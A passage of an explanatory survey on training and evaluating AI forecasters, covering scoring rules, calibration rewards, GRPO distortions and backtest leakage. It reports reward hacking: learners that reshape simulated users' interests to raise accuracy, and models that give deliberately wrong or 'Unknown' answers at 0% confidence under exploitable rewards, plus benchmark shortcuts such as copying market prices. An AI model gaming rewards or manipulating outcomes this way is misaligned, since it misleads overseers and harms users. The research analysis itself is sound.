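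Without the outer loop, the learners almost always learned to defect, but with the outer loop, they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection. This happened even when selection took place after every round and was based only on that round's reward, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. If one learner in a cooperating population switches to defecting, it gets ½ once, and the outer loop copies it. After that, the defectors' previous moves reduce their reward to −½, below the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop starts to remove them.

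Krueger and colleagues also produced this behaviour without an outer loop, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Even when set to ignore future rewards, the learner came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly tried cooperating after it had already cooperated and defecting after it had already defected, which made cooperating look better than it was in any single round. The result needed a special starting point, without which the learner always ended up defecting.

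### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. The learners train in parallel copies of the same environment and move to a different copy after each round. If a learner sacrifices its current reward to improve an environment, the benefit goes to the next learner there and improves that rival's chances of selection. With enough copies, no learner returns to the same one before the next selection.

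Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop in both tests, except in small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The learner predicted which article a user would click, and the service put the predicted favourite at the top. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The learner could therefore raise its accuracy by changing users' interests or by keeping users whose clicks it could predict best.

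These changes occurred with or without an outer loop, because Krueger and colleagues had built them into the environment. Over 20 trials, population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred rounds. At equal accuracy, learners under population-based training caused more change than other learners when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and a user base that changed faster than people's interests.

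Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes when combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart, so a prediction that works in one may not work in another. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other. Forecasts of a national election can't meet that condition because there is only one electorate.

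### Larger models

In *Safe Predictive Agents With Joint Scoring Rules*, a blog post about the zero-sum project, Hudson doubts that repeating the experiments with larger models would reveal much about AI systems that pursue goals, though it might expose problems that don't appear in small models. Hudson also suggests using population-based training to produce a manipulative forecaster, then training a second model on human ratings of the outcomes it forecasts. The second model might learn to make the world predictable instead of giving people what they want.

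The closest recent work on larger models studies networks that predict themselves. Such a network's parameters determine both the forecast and the behaviour being forecast, so training can improve the match by changing either. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) demonstrates this in small networks. Classifiers also trained to predict their own internal states became simpler by two measures, and so easier to predict. The effect was larger when training gave more weight to self-prediction.

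*Self-CTRL* (2026) found something similar in a language model, using reinforcement learning to make the model's behaviour consistent with its stated rules. A separate predictor that didn't see those rules correctly predicted the model's behaviour 73.0% of the time before training and 78.5% after training that changed the behaviour to fit the rules. When only the explanations were trained, its accuracy was 73.2%. However, a baseline that also trained behaviour reached 81.5%, so the increase isn't specific to matching the rules. The paper's explanation is that the rules were vague, so following them pushed the model towards generic good behaviour.

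Behaviour can also shift when nothing rewards the shift. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, even though the training targets described how the models behaved before the change. On one test, the models' descriptions of themselves became more accurate, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models. Part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from the models becoming more typical. The paper recommends measuring each model's behaviour again after training and scoring its forecasts against the new measurements.

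*Looking Inward* (2024) had earlier checked for a related problem by reselecting the test prompts so that behaviour was about equally varied before and after training. The models still predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

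## Experiments that train AI models on forecast scores

Developers who train a language model to forecast usually start with questions that have already resolved. For each question, they pick a date before anyone knew the answer and give the model only information from before that date. They then score the forecast against the known outcome and base the reward on the score. Because the events are already over, forecasts made during training cannot influence them, so the model cannot earn a higher reward by steering them.

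Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example, AlphaBet, in *ALPHABET*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available language model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. All the events came after the model's release, so it could not have memorised their outcomes. Before giving its forecast, the model could search for and read news articles in an archive and run small programs. The researchers asked about most events on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks, and the model made 16 separate attempts at each. To prevent leakage, the archive hid articles published after the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats leakage as a central problem for the field.

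A strictly proper score rewards honest probabilities, but what a model learns also depends on what else its developers reward, how the training algorithm processes the score, and whether the forecasts are scored against outcomes.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Many models have to give both an answer and a level of confidence in it. The usual training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and penalises a wrong guess no more than a response of "I don't know", so models trained this way tend to become overconfident.

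Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to correct this by subtracting the Brier loss of the stated confidence. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

Reward = c − (q − c)²

Combining two goals like this could go wrong. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% confidence has a perfect Brier loss of zero, so it might pay to give up accuracy for the sake of calibration. The sums show that it doesn't. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being correct. The best confidence to state is p, because the Brier score is proper and the correctness reward does not depend on the confidence. The expected reward is then

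p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 25% chance of being correct earns 0.06 on average, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.64. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so any honest attempt with some chance of being correct earns more on average.

The log score is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work here. If the developers replace the Brier loss with a log penalty, the expected reward at honest confidence becomes p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

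| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward with the Brier loss | Expected reward with the log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the log penalty, a model earns more reward on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt that has a 25% chance of success. The same is true whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Reporting its true confidence is still optimal for whichever answer it gives, so the reward distorts the answer but leaves the confidence accurate.

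Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options, each with its own hidden probability. The model saw up to five past draws before predicting the next one. If it was really unsure, the instructions allowed it to answer "−1", which was never correct, with 0% confidence. After training with the log penalty, a language model with 7 billion parameters gave that answer to nearly every question, which resulted in 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. The same model trained with the Brier loss predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. The game was designed to make giving up attractive, since the model could rarely be confident and the instructions explicitly offered the "−1" option.

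They then ran a more realistic test with HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average calibration error on six other datasets |
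|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Brier loss only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The combined Brier reward removed most of the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets the improvement was smaller, and the model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. The model trained with the log penalty was slightly less accurate, but Damani and colleagues found no sign that it had learned to exploit the reward by giving wrong answers. They suggest that whether models do this depends on the data and the size of the model.

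The last row of the table shows the simplest case of exploitation. Damani and colleagues continued training the model, which had already been trained for correctness, on the Brier loss alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

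### Which confidence rewards can be exploited

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out in general when a reward of this kind is safe. Write f(q) for the reward for a correct answer given with confidence q, and g(q) for the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that honest confidence and the best available answer are both optimal exactly when the rewards meet these conditions:

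- At every confidence level, q × (slope of f) + (1 − q) × (slope of g) = 0.
- As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At the lowest confidence the model can state, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. They also mean that the gap between f and g can only widen as confidence rises. If a correct answer is worth at least as much as a wrong one at the bottom of the scale, it is therefore worth at least as much everywhere, and the model never gains by choosing a worse answer. (Ties are possible under these conditions, as with the plain correctness reward, which pays the same whatever the stated confidence.)

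The Brier reward just meets the last condition, since correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If developers double the weight of the Brier loss, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. The model can then exploit the reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. The log penalty violates the condition more severely, because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. Reducing its weight to about 0.19 makes it safe at confidence levels above 0.5%, and developers can rule out lower levels.

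Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar modified version of HotpotQA, in which the harder questions were missing relevant paragraphs.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
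| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

This time both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy. With the doubled Brier loss, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as we would expect if the model was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under both rewards, compared with 39% to 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

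But the same rewards did little harm on two other datasets. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, training with the log penalty gave an accuracy of 64.7%, compared with 65.7% when only correctness was rewarded. An exploitable reward therefore doesn't always lead to exploitation, and nobody has yet established when it will. The difference between Tan and colleagues' result and Damani and colleagues' is also unexplained. Damani and colleagues tested their log-trained model on questions with both paragraphs present, where a model gains least by giving up. That choice of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' model lost most of its accuracy even on the easy questions.

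A safe reward can also produce a poor model. Training on a safe hybrid of the two scores gave only 33% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, 20 percentage points less than training on correctness alone. The conditions describe the best possible behaviour under a reward, which training may not reach.

This also explains why strictly proper rewards can leave models with different biases. Tan and colleagues designed a series of safe rewards, some of which punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, while others do the reverse. Honest forecasts maximise the expected reward under all of them, but models trained with the first kind generally ended up more confident than models trained with the second.

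### How the training algorithm can change the target

Even a proper score with nothing added to it can teach the wrong probability if the training algorithm rescales it. *Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, has the model make several attempts at the same question. It then gives each attempt a rating called its advantage:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

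Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the average reward is harmless because it shifts every attempt's reward by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread, keeps the updates similar in size from one question to the next. This seems reasonable in mathematics, where each answer is either right or wrong, but it causes a problem with uncertain events because the spread of the scores depends on the outcome.

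Suppose the evidence gives an event a 70% chance. The model's attempts vary by about 15 percentage points around 67%. If the event happens, their Brier losses have a spread of about 0.1. If it doesn't, the spread is about 0.2, because the forecasts are further from the outcome and squared error grows faster at a distance. Dividing by the spread multiplies the updates by 10 when the event happens and only by 5 when it doesn't. The training therefore behaves as if the two outcomes had weights of

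0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5

and the probability it teaches is 7/8.5, or about 82%.

The distortion grows as the forecast moves. When attempts cluster tightly around a forecast q, the ratio of the two spreads is about q to 1 − q, for any smooth strictly proper score. The algorithm therefore pushes the forecast towards odds equal to the true odds multiplied by q/(1 − q). A model that correctly forecasts 70% is pushed towards 84%, and once it gets there, towards 93% and then 97%. Forecasts eventually rise to the top of the scale for any event with a true chance above 50%, and fall to the bottom for less likely events.

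In the first experiment in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) invented 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability, and trained a minimal model that could forecast anything from 1% to 99%. With standard GRPO and a log-score reward, the model learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below.

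In their second experiment, they used real biological data to train a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. In both experiments, they compared GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the spread, and with PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't either.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, invented questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, invented questions | Accuracy, gene experiments |
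|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |

Accuracy here counts only whether the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, so it barely changed, and a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the overconfidence. The size of the error in the gene experiments depends on when training stops. The reward on held-out questions began to fall early in the GRPO run, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately kept a late version of the model to see where the forecasts would end up. Stopping when that reward peaked would have produced a less overconfident model.

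Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They prove that, for large groups of attempts, each update pushes the forecasts towards targets calculated by dividing each outcome's true probability by that outcome's spread, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The targets match the true probabilities only if all the spreads are equal. This division can make a forecast overconfident, but with several outcomes it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. The proof assumes that the model has the same evidence in every attempt, whereas in AlphaBet's training each attempt may find different articles.

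They also tested the effect directly by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. With either reward, the division made both scores steadily worse as training went on. The share of questions where the outcome the model rated most likely was correct didn't differ significantly. The division mainly harmed calibration, by making forecasts too extreme, and did much less harm to the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

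Leaving out the division is an easy fix, and several groups that train models on proper scores have adopted it, including Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues. The good calibration results from these two groups therefore depend on the algorithm as well as on the reward.

Capping the penalty can also make a proper score improper. Developers often cap the log score's penalty to keep training stable, because the score has no lower limit. In AlphaBet's log-score runs, any probability below 0.1% counted as 0.1%. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance then does best to report 0%, because the penalty if the outcome occurs is the same and the extra probability can go to other outcomes. This distortion is tiny, and the main AlphaBet runs avoided it by using the Brier score, which needs no cap.

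### What AlphaBet gained from training

Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on two sets of questions, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX, about events from March to May 2026, after the training period. The table gives Brier scores summed over all possible outcomes, which range from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
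| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Before training, the model was only slightly better than a forecaster who knew nothing. Training brought it close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general-purpose model from Anthropic. These gains come from the whole method, and the table doesn't measure how much leaving out the division contributed, because all the AlphaBet versions in it leave it out.

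A model can lower its Brier score by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into better probabilities. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then gave each collection to several models that could not search. Every one of these models scored better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models were given the same articles, the trained model scored better by about 0.06, so most of the improvement in this test came from better probabilities. The trained model was also ahead by 0.035 with no articles, so part of what it had learned was to state better probabilities regardless of the evidence.

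Training on several dates per event instead of one helped early forecasts most. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The score remains proper when events are reused, because the honest forecast on each date is still the best one given the information available to the model then. But the same outcome settles all of an event's forecasts, so four dates for one event provide less information than four separate events.

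### Training on outcomes or on market prices

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a model forecasts 70% in one attempt and 80% in another. The overconfident forecast has the lower Brier loss whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten, and the algorithm reinforces it each time. The 70% forecast's loss is only 0.01 lower on average, and it would take about 340 such questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

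One way to reduce this noise is to reward the model for matching the price on a prediction market. If the price is 70%, the honest attempt always has a loss of 0 and the other always has a loss of 0.01. Prices are also available immediately, so developers don't have to wait for events to resolve. On many questions, prices would also be good training targets. AlphaBet's average log score on Forecast-Dojo was 0.73 below that of the crowd's forecast before training, and still 0.40 below it afterwards.

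The drawback of training on market prices is that the model learns to predict the price instead of the event. Under squared error, its best forecast is the price it expects. If a market puts unlikely events at 5% when only 2% of them happen, the model learns to say 5%, and a model that matched prices perfectly would make exactly the market's errors. Training on outcomes doesn't limit a model to the market's accuracy. A model rewarded for matching prices might also learn to repeat the prevailing opinion in news coverage, which would be little help on questions that nobody has discussed.

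In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes a compromise meant to make the reward less noisy. It mixes the log score on the actual outcome with an expected log score under a reference forecast, which comes from several leading AI models given the same question. Mantic illustrates the noise with 250 simulated outcomes, where an overconfident forecast had a better log score than a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average, by 1.16.

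When a model is trained on a weighted average of two log scores, one against the outcome and one against a reference forecast, it gets the highest expected score by reporting the same weighted average of the true chance and the reference forecast. If the true chance is 70%, the reference forecast is 60% and the weights are equal, the best report is 65%. The reference reduces the noise but biases the model towards the reference's errors. A more accurate reference causes less bias. Giving more weight to the outcome also reduces the bias but brings back the noise.

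Mantic used this reward to train Inkling 2 Small, a language model from Thinking Machines Lab, to do research as well as make forecasts. In an earlier experiment, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic had trained a model only to make forecasts from research that other agents had done.

Mantic had difficulty finding enough questions. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 were left after Mantic removed duplicates, low-quality questions and questions on topics such as sport, weather and cryptocurrency prices. It therefore had language models write 45,000 new questions from news reports, such as how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by the end of June 2026.

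Improvements on the generated questions carried over to questions from the public sites. The trained model was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at one fifteenth of the cost per forecast, on 200 held-out questions from those sites and Mantic's own platform. All 200 had forecast dates after the model's knowledge cutoff. This comparison covers the whole system, including its search tools and the new questions, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the mixed reward.

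### Blurred weather forecasts

Early neural weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, show how a poorly chosen training target can distort forecasts. They were trained to produce a single map of future weather with the smallest possible squared error. The further ahead they forecast, the smoother their maps became, and small, intense features faded.

Suppose a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry. A map that places the storm over one town is wrong half the time, so its expected squared error in each town is 0.5 × 100² = 5,000. A map with 50 mm in both towns scores better, with an error of 50² = 2,500, although it shows weather that cannot happen. Squared error rewards a forecaster for reporting the average, and averaging many possible storms produces a blurred map. Squared error works well for yes/no events because the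 average outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, is the probability of yes.

Later models produce many possible maps instead of one. Some, like Google DeepMind's GenCast, learn to generate realistic samples of future weather. Others train on the *continuous ranked probability score*, a proper score for forecasts of quantities. For a set of sampled forecasts, this score is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two randomly chosen samples, so lower scores are better.

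In the example, a forecaster who always says 50 mm scores 50 in each town. If half the samples show 100 mm and half show none, their average distance to the outcome is still 50, but they are also 50 apart on average. Subtracting half of that gap gives a score of 50 − 25 = 25. The model can now predict sharp storms in each map and show its uncertainty through the differences between the maps.

When developers apply this score to each place separately, it checks only the probabilities for that place. A set in which half the maps show heavy rain in both towns and half show none in either would also score 25, even though the storm can hit only one of the towns.

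## Backtests, benchmarks and tournaments of AI forecasters

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that nobody can know yet, wait for the outcomes and score the forecasts. This can take months or years, and by then developers have often replaced the model. Most developers therefore run *backtests*, in which they ask the model to predict past events as if from an earlier date and score the answers immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes many flaws in backtests that can let a model score well without forecasting well. The paper identifies several of these flaws in published benchmarks but does not prove that they raised the reported scores.

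### Outcomes in the training data

A model's training text may already include the outcome of a question. Testers therefore use questions that resolved after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text supposedly ends. Developers publish this date for most models, but it is only approximate. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, it replied that there was no record of one. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting.) A model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves testers with fewer questions.

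Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1, then

Brier loss with leakage = (1 − w)² × honest Brier loss

Suppose the honest forecast for an event is 40% and the event happens, giving a Brier loss of 0.36. If leaked information moves a model's forecast halfway towards the outcome, to 70%, the loss falls to 0.09. This partial leak gives the model three quarters of the benefit of knowing the outcome. The benefit of leaks is greatest for events that surprised people and then received a lot of coverage.

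Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison where leakage was impossible, scoring five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. Four of the five models still did significantly better, relative to the crowd, on the older half of their questions. Models know more about the months around their cutoff, and as this knowledge goes stale, their scores drop in a way that looks just like leakage.

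They also prove that scores alone cannot separate the two effects, however many questions there are. A model with an average Brier loss of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff could have an honest loss anywhere from 0.15 to 1.

Measuring leakage therefore requires outside information. If the cutoff date is known, testers can look for a sudden jump in the loss at that date, because without leakage the model's knowledge should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with an older one that cannot have seen the outcomes. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among leading models, and no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison. The first method measures leakage only near the cutoff and can miss small amounts, and the second fails if the two models' knowledge fades differently.

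*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, because models cannot reliably separate earlier knowledge from later knowledge. It instead proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, tracing each one to a date and basing the forecast only on claims from before the cutoff. This addresses leaks in the written reasoning, but the model that combines the remaining claims may still have memorised the outcome.

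### Search results from the future

Information can also leak through what a model reads during the test. Xu and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, as opposed to *parametric leakage* from the training data. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, with results limited to January–September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

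Pages that really are old can still leak information to a forecaster through their search ranking, because the ranking reflects what became important later. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for fantasy TV shows before 2011 returned a discussion of *Game of Thrones*, which was then still only a book.

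The usual remedy is to let the model search only an archive of articles saved before the forecast date, as in AlphaBet's training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a benchmark with about 20,000 archived documents per question. An archive prevents later edits, but the ranking of search results can still leak information if a recent model does the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, though this may find worse articles.

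Filtering out pages that reveal the outcome introduces another bias. These pages may have contained misleading evidence before they were updated with the outcome, and removing them prevents mistakes the model might have made at the time.

### Questions that give away the answer

A backtest question can give away its answer if only one answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For example, a backtest run in 2025 might ask a model to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions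 for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions written from news reports after the event have a different problem, because news is mostly about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite one that asked whether someone would discover a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street during a few days of November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model that recognises this style of question can safely answer yes.

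To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on these questions, without giving it any news articles. It answered up to 80% of later four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When they recreated the dataset with a newer question-writing model and better instructions, accuracy was still 55%. On yes/no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, accuracy was 55% and 59% respectively, not far above chance.

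Writing questions after the events also leaves some questions out. If a company closes early in the year, few later articles mention it, so hardly anyone will write a question about its autumn revenue, although the correct answer would be zero. Some developers add altered versions of each question with the opposite answer, but many of these versions are still too specific. Mantic's 45,000 training questions also came from news reports, but its model improved on questions from public sites too, so it can't have learned only these clues.

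### Base rates and market prices

A model can get a respectable score just by predicting the base rate for every question. In Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved "no". A forecaster who gave a 33% chance of "yes" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and had a Brier loss of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Calibration can even favour this kind of guessing. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of its favourites won when it had forecast 10%. But its forecasts are much more useful, and their average Brier loss is lower, at 0.0085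 compared with 0.0099.

An average Brier score also gives little credit for skill on rare events. Suppose half the questions are about events with a 50% chance, the other half are about events with a 5% chance, and a model starts by forecasting those base rates. Perfect forecasts on the 5% questions would lower its average loss by only 0.024. Reducing its loss on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 would lower the average by 0.05.

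Copying other people's forecasts is another shortcut. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the market price from ten days before the deadline. ForecastBench tests its own baseline models with and without this price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares the results on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models got nearly all their apparent skill from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

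Paleka and colleagues propose giving every forecaster the market price and measuring only how much they improve on it. Forecasters then gain nothing by copying the price, but the method works only where a market exists and its price leaves room for improvement. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

### Good scores without good reasoning

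Lee and colleagues argue that getting the right answer without sound intermediate steps is almost impossible in mathematics and programming but easy in forecasting, because an exaggerated forecast scores better than a careful one whenever the likelier outcome happens. Exaggeration scores worse over many new questions, but training data contain few comparable events. US presidential elections, for example, take place only once every four years. A model that trains on the same questions repeatedly can be rewarded for pushing its forecasts towards 0% or 100% without getting better at research or reasoning.

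Lee and colleagues suggest adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another model, or for correct answers to related questions. They have not tested these ideas. Xu and colleagues warn that a forecast may not follow from the reasoning written above it, even if that reasoning is coherent.

A large set of questions does not always reveal an overconfident model, because many of the outcomes may depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues consider a model asked in September 2024 about US politics and the economy in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible results of the November election. A model that assumes one candidate will win does better than the honest forecaster on all these questions if that candidate wins.

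Their simplified version uses a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of "yes", and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. The honest forecast is 50%, with an average log score of −0.69, where higher is better. A forecaster who assumes heads and always says 67% averages −0.64 if the coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails. With enough questions, and some forecasters assuming heads and others tails, one of these gamblers will almost certainly come first. Adding questions makes this more certain, because the same coin affects them all. This can happen without anyone gambling on purpose, since when a benchmark compares many models with different biases, the models whose biases happened to match the outcomes will come first.

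Testing models over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, makes this less likely. It is unclear whether current models bet this way, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that the models are consistent enough to do so.

### Live tests and other safeguards

Live questions prevent outcomes from leaking because the answers do not exist yet. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to bots every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. It also hid the forecasts of the professionals it was comparing the bots with. Bots can still copy prices from public markets, and a season's questions can depend on the same few events.

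Scores also depend on whether each question is resolved correctly. If 3% of answers are recorded wrongly, an event with a 1% chance will resolve "yes" about 4% of the time, so a forecast of 4% has the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues mention error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search system resolved questions.

A fixed question set stops forecasters from choosing the easy questions. On ForecastBench, models must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and any missing forecast counts as 50%. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so skipping questions hurts a bot's ranking. In spring 2026, one bot had an average score good enough for the top five but came 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions.

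A fixed question set will soon end up in training data. The choice of questions also determines which skills a set measures. In a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half came from a single database of armed conflicts and used one of two templates.

Using several metrics makes it harder to exploit a flaw in any one of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. The cardinal forecaster who said 1% every time would look good on calibration and worse on the other two. An organiser could also keep secret which score will decide the ranking, so that anyone exploiting a flaw has to guess which score to target. This doesn't hurt an honest forecaster if every candidate score is strictly proper, because the same report is best under all of them. But neither approach helps against leakage, which improves every score.

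Metaculus has found bot makers exploiting a flaw in one of its metrics. Some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, used a scoring formula meant for continuous quantities. Bots could raise their scores by putting all their probability on whole numbers, in a "porcupine distribution" of narrow spikes that human forecasters could not easily draw on the website. Metaculus now converts these questions to a different format when it finds them.

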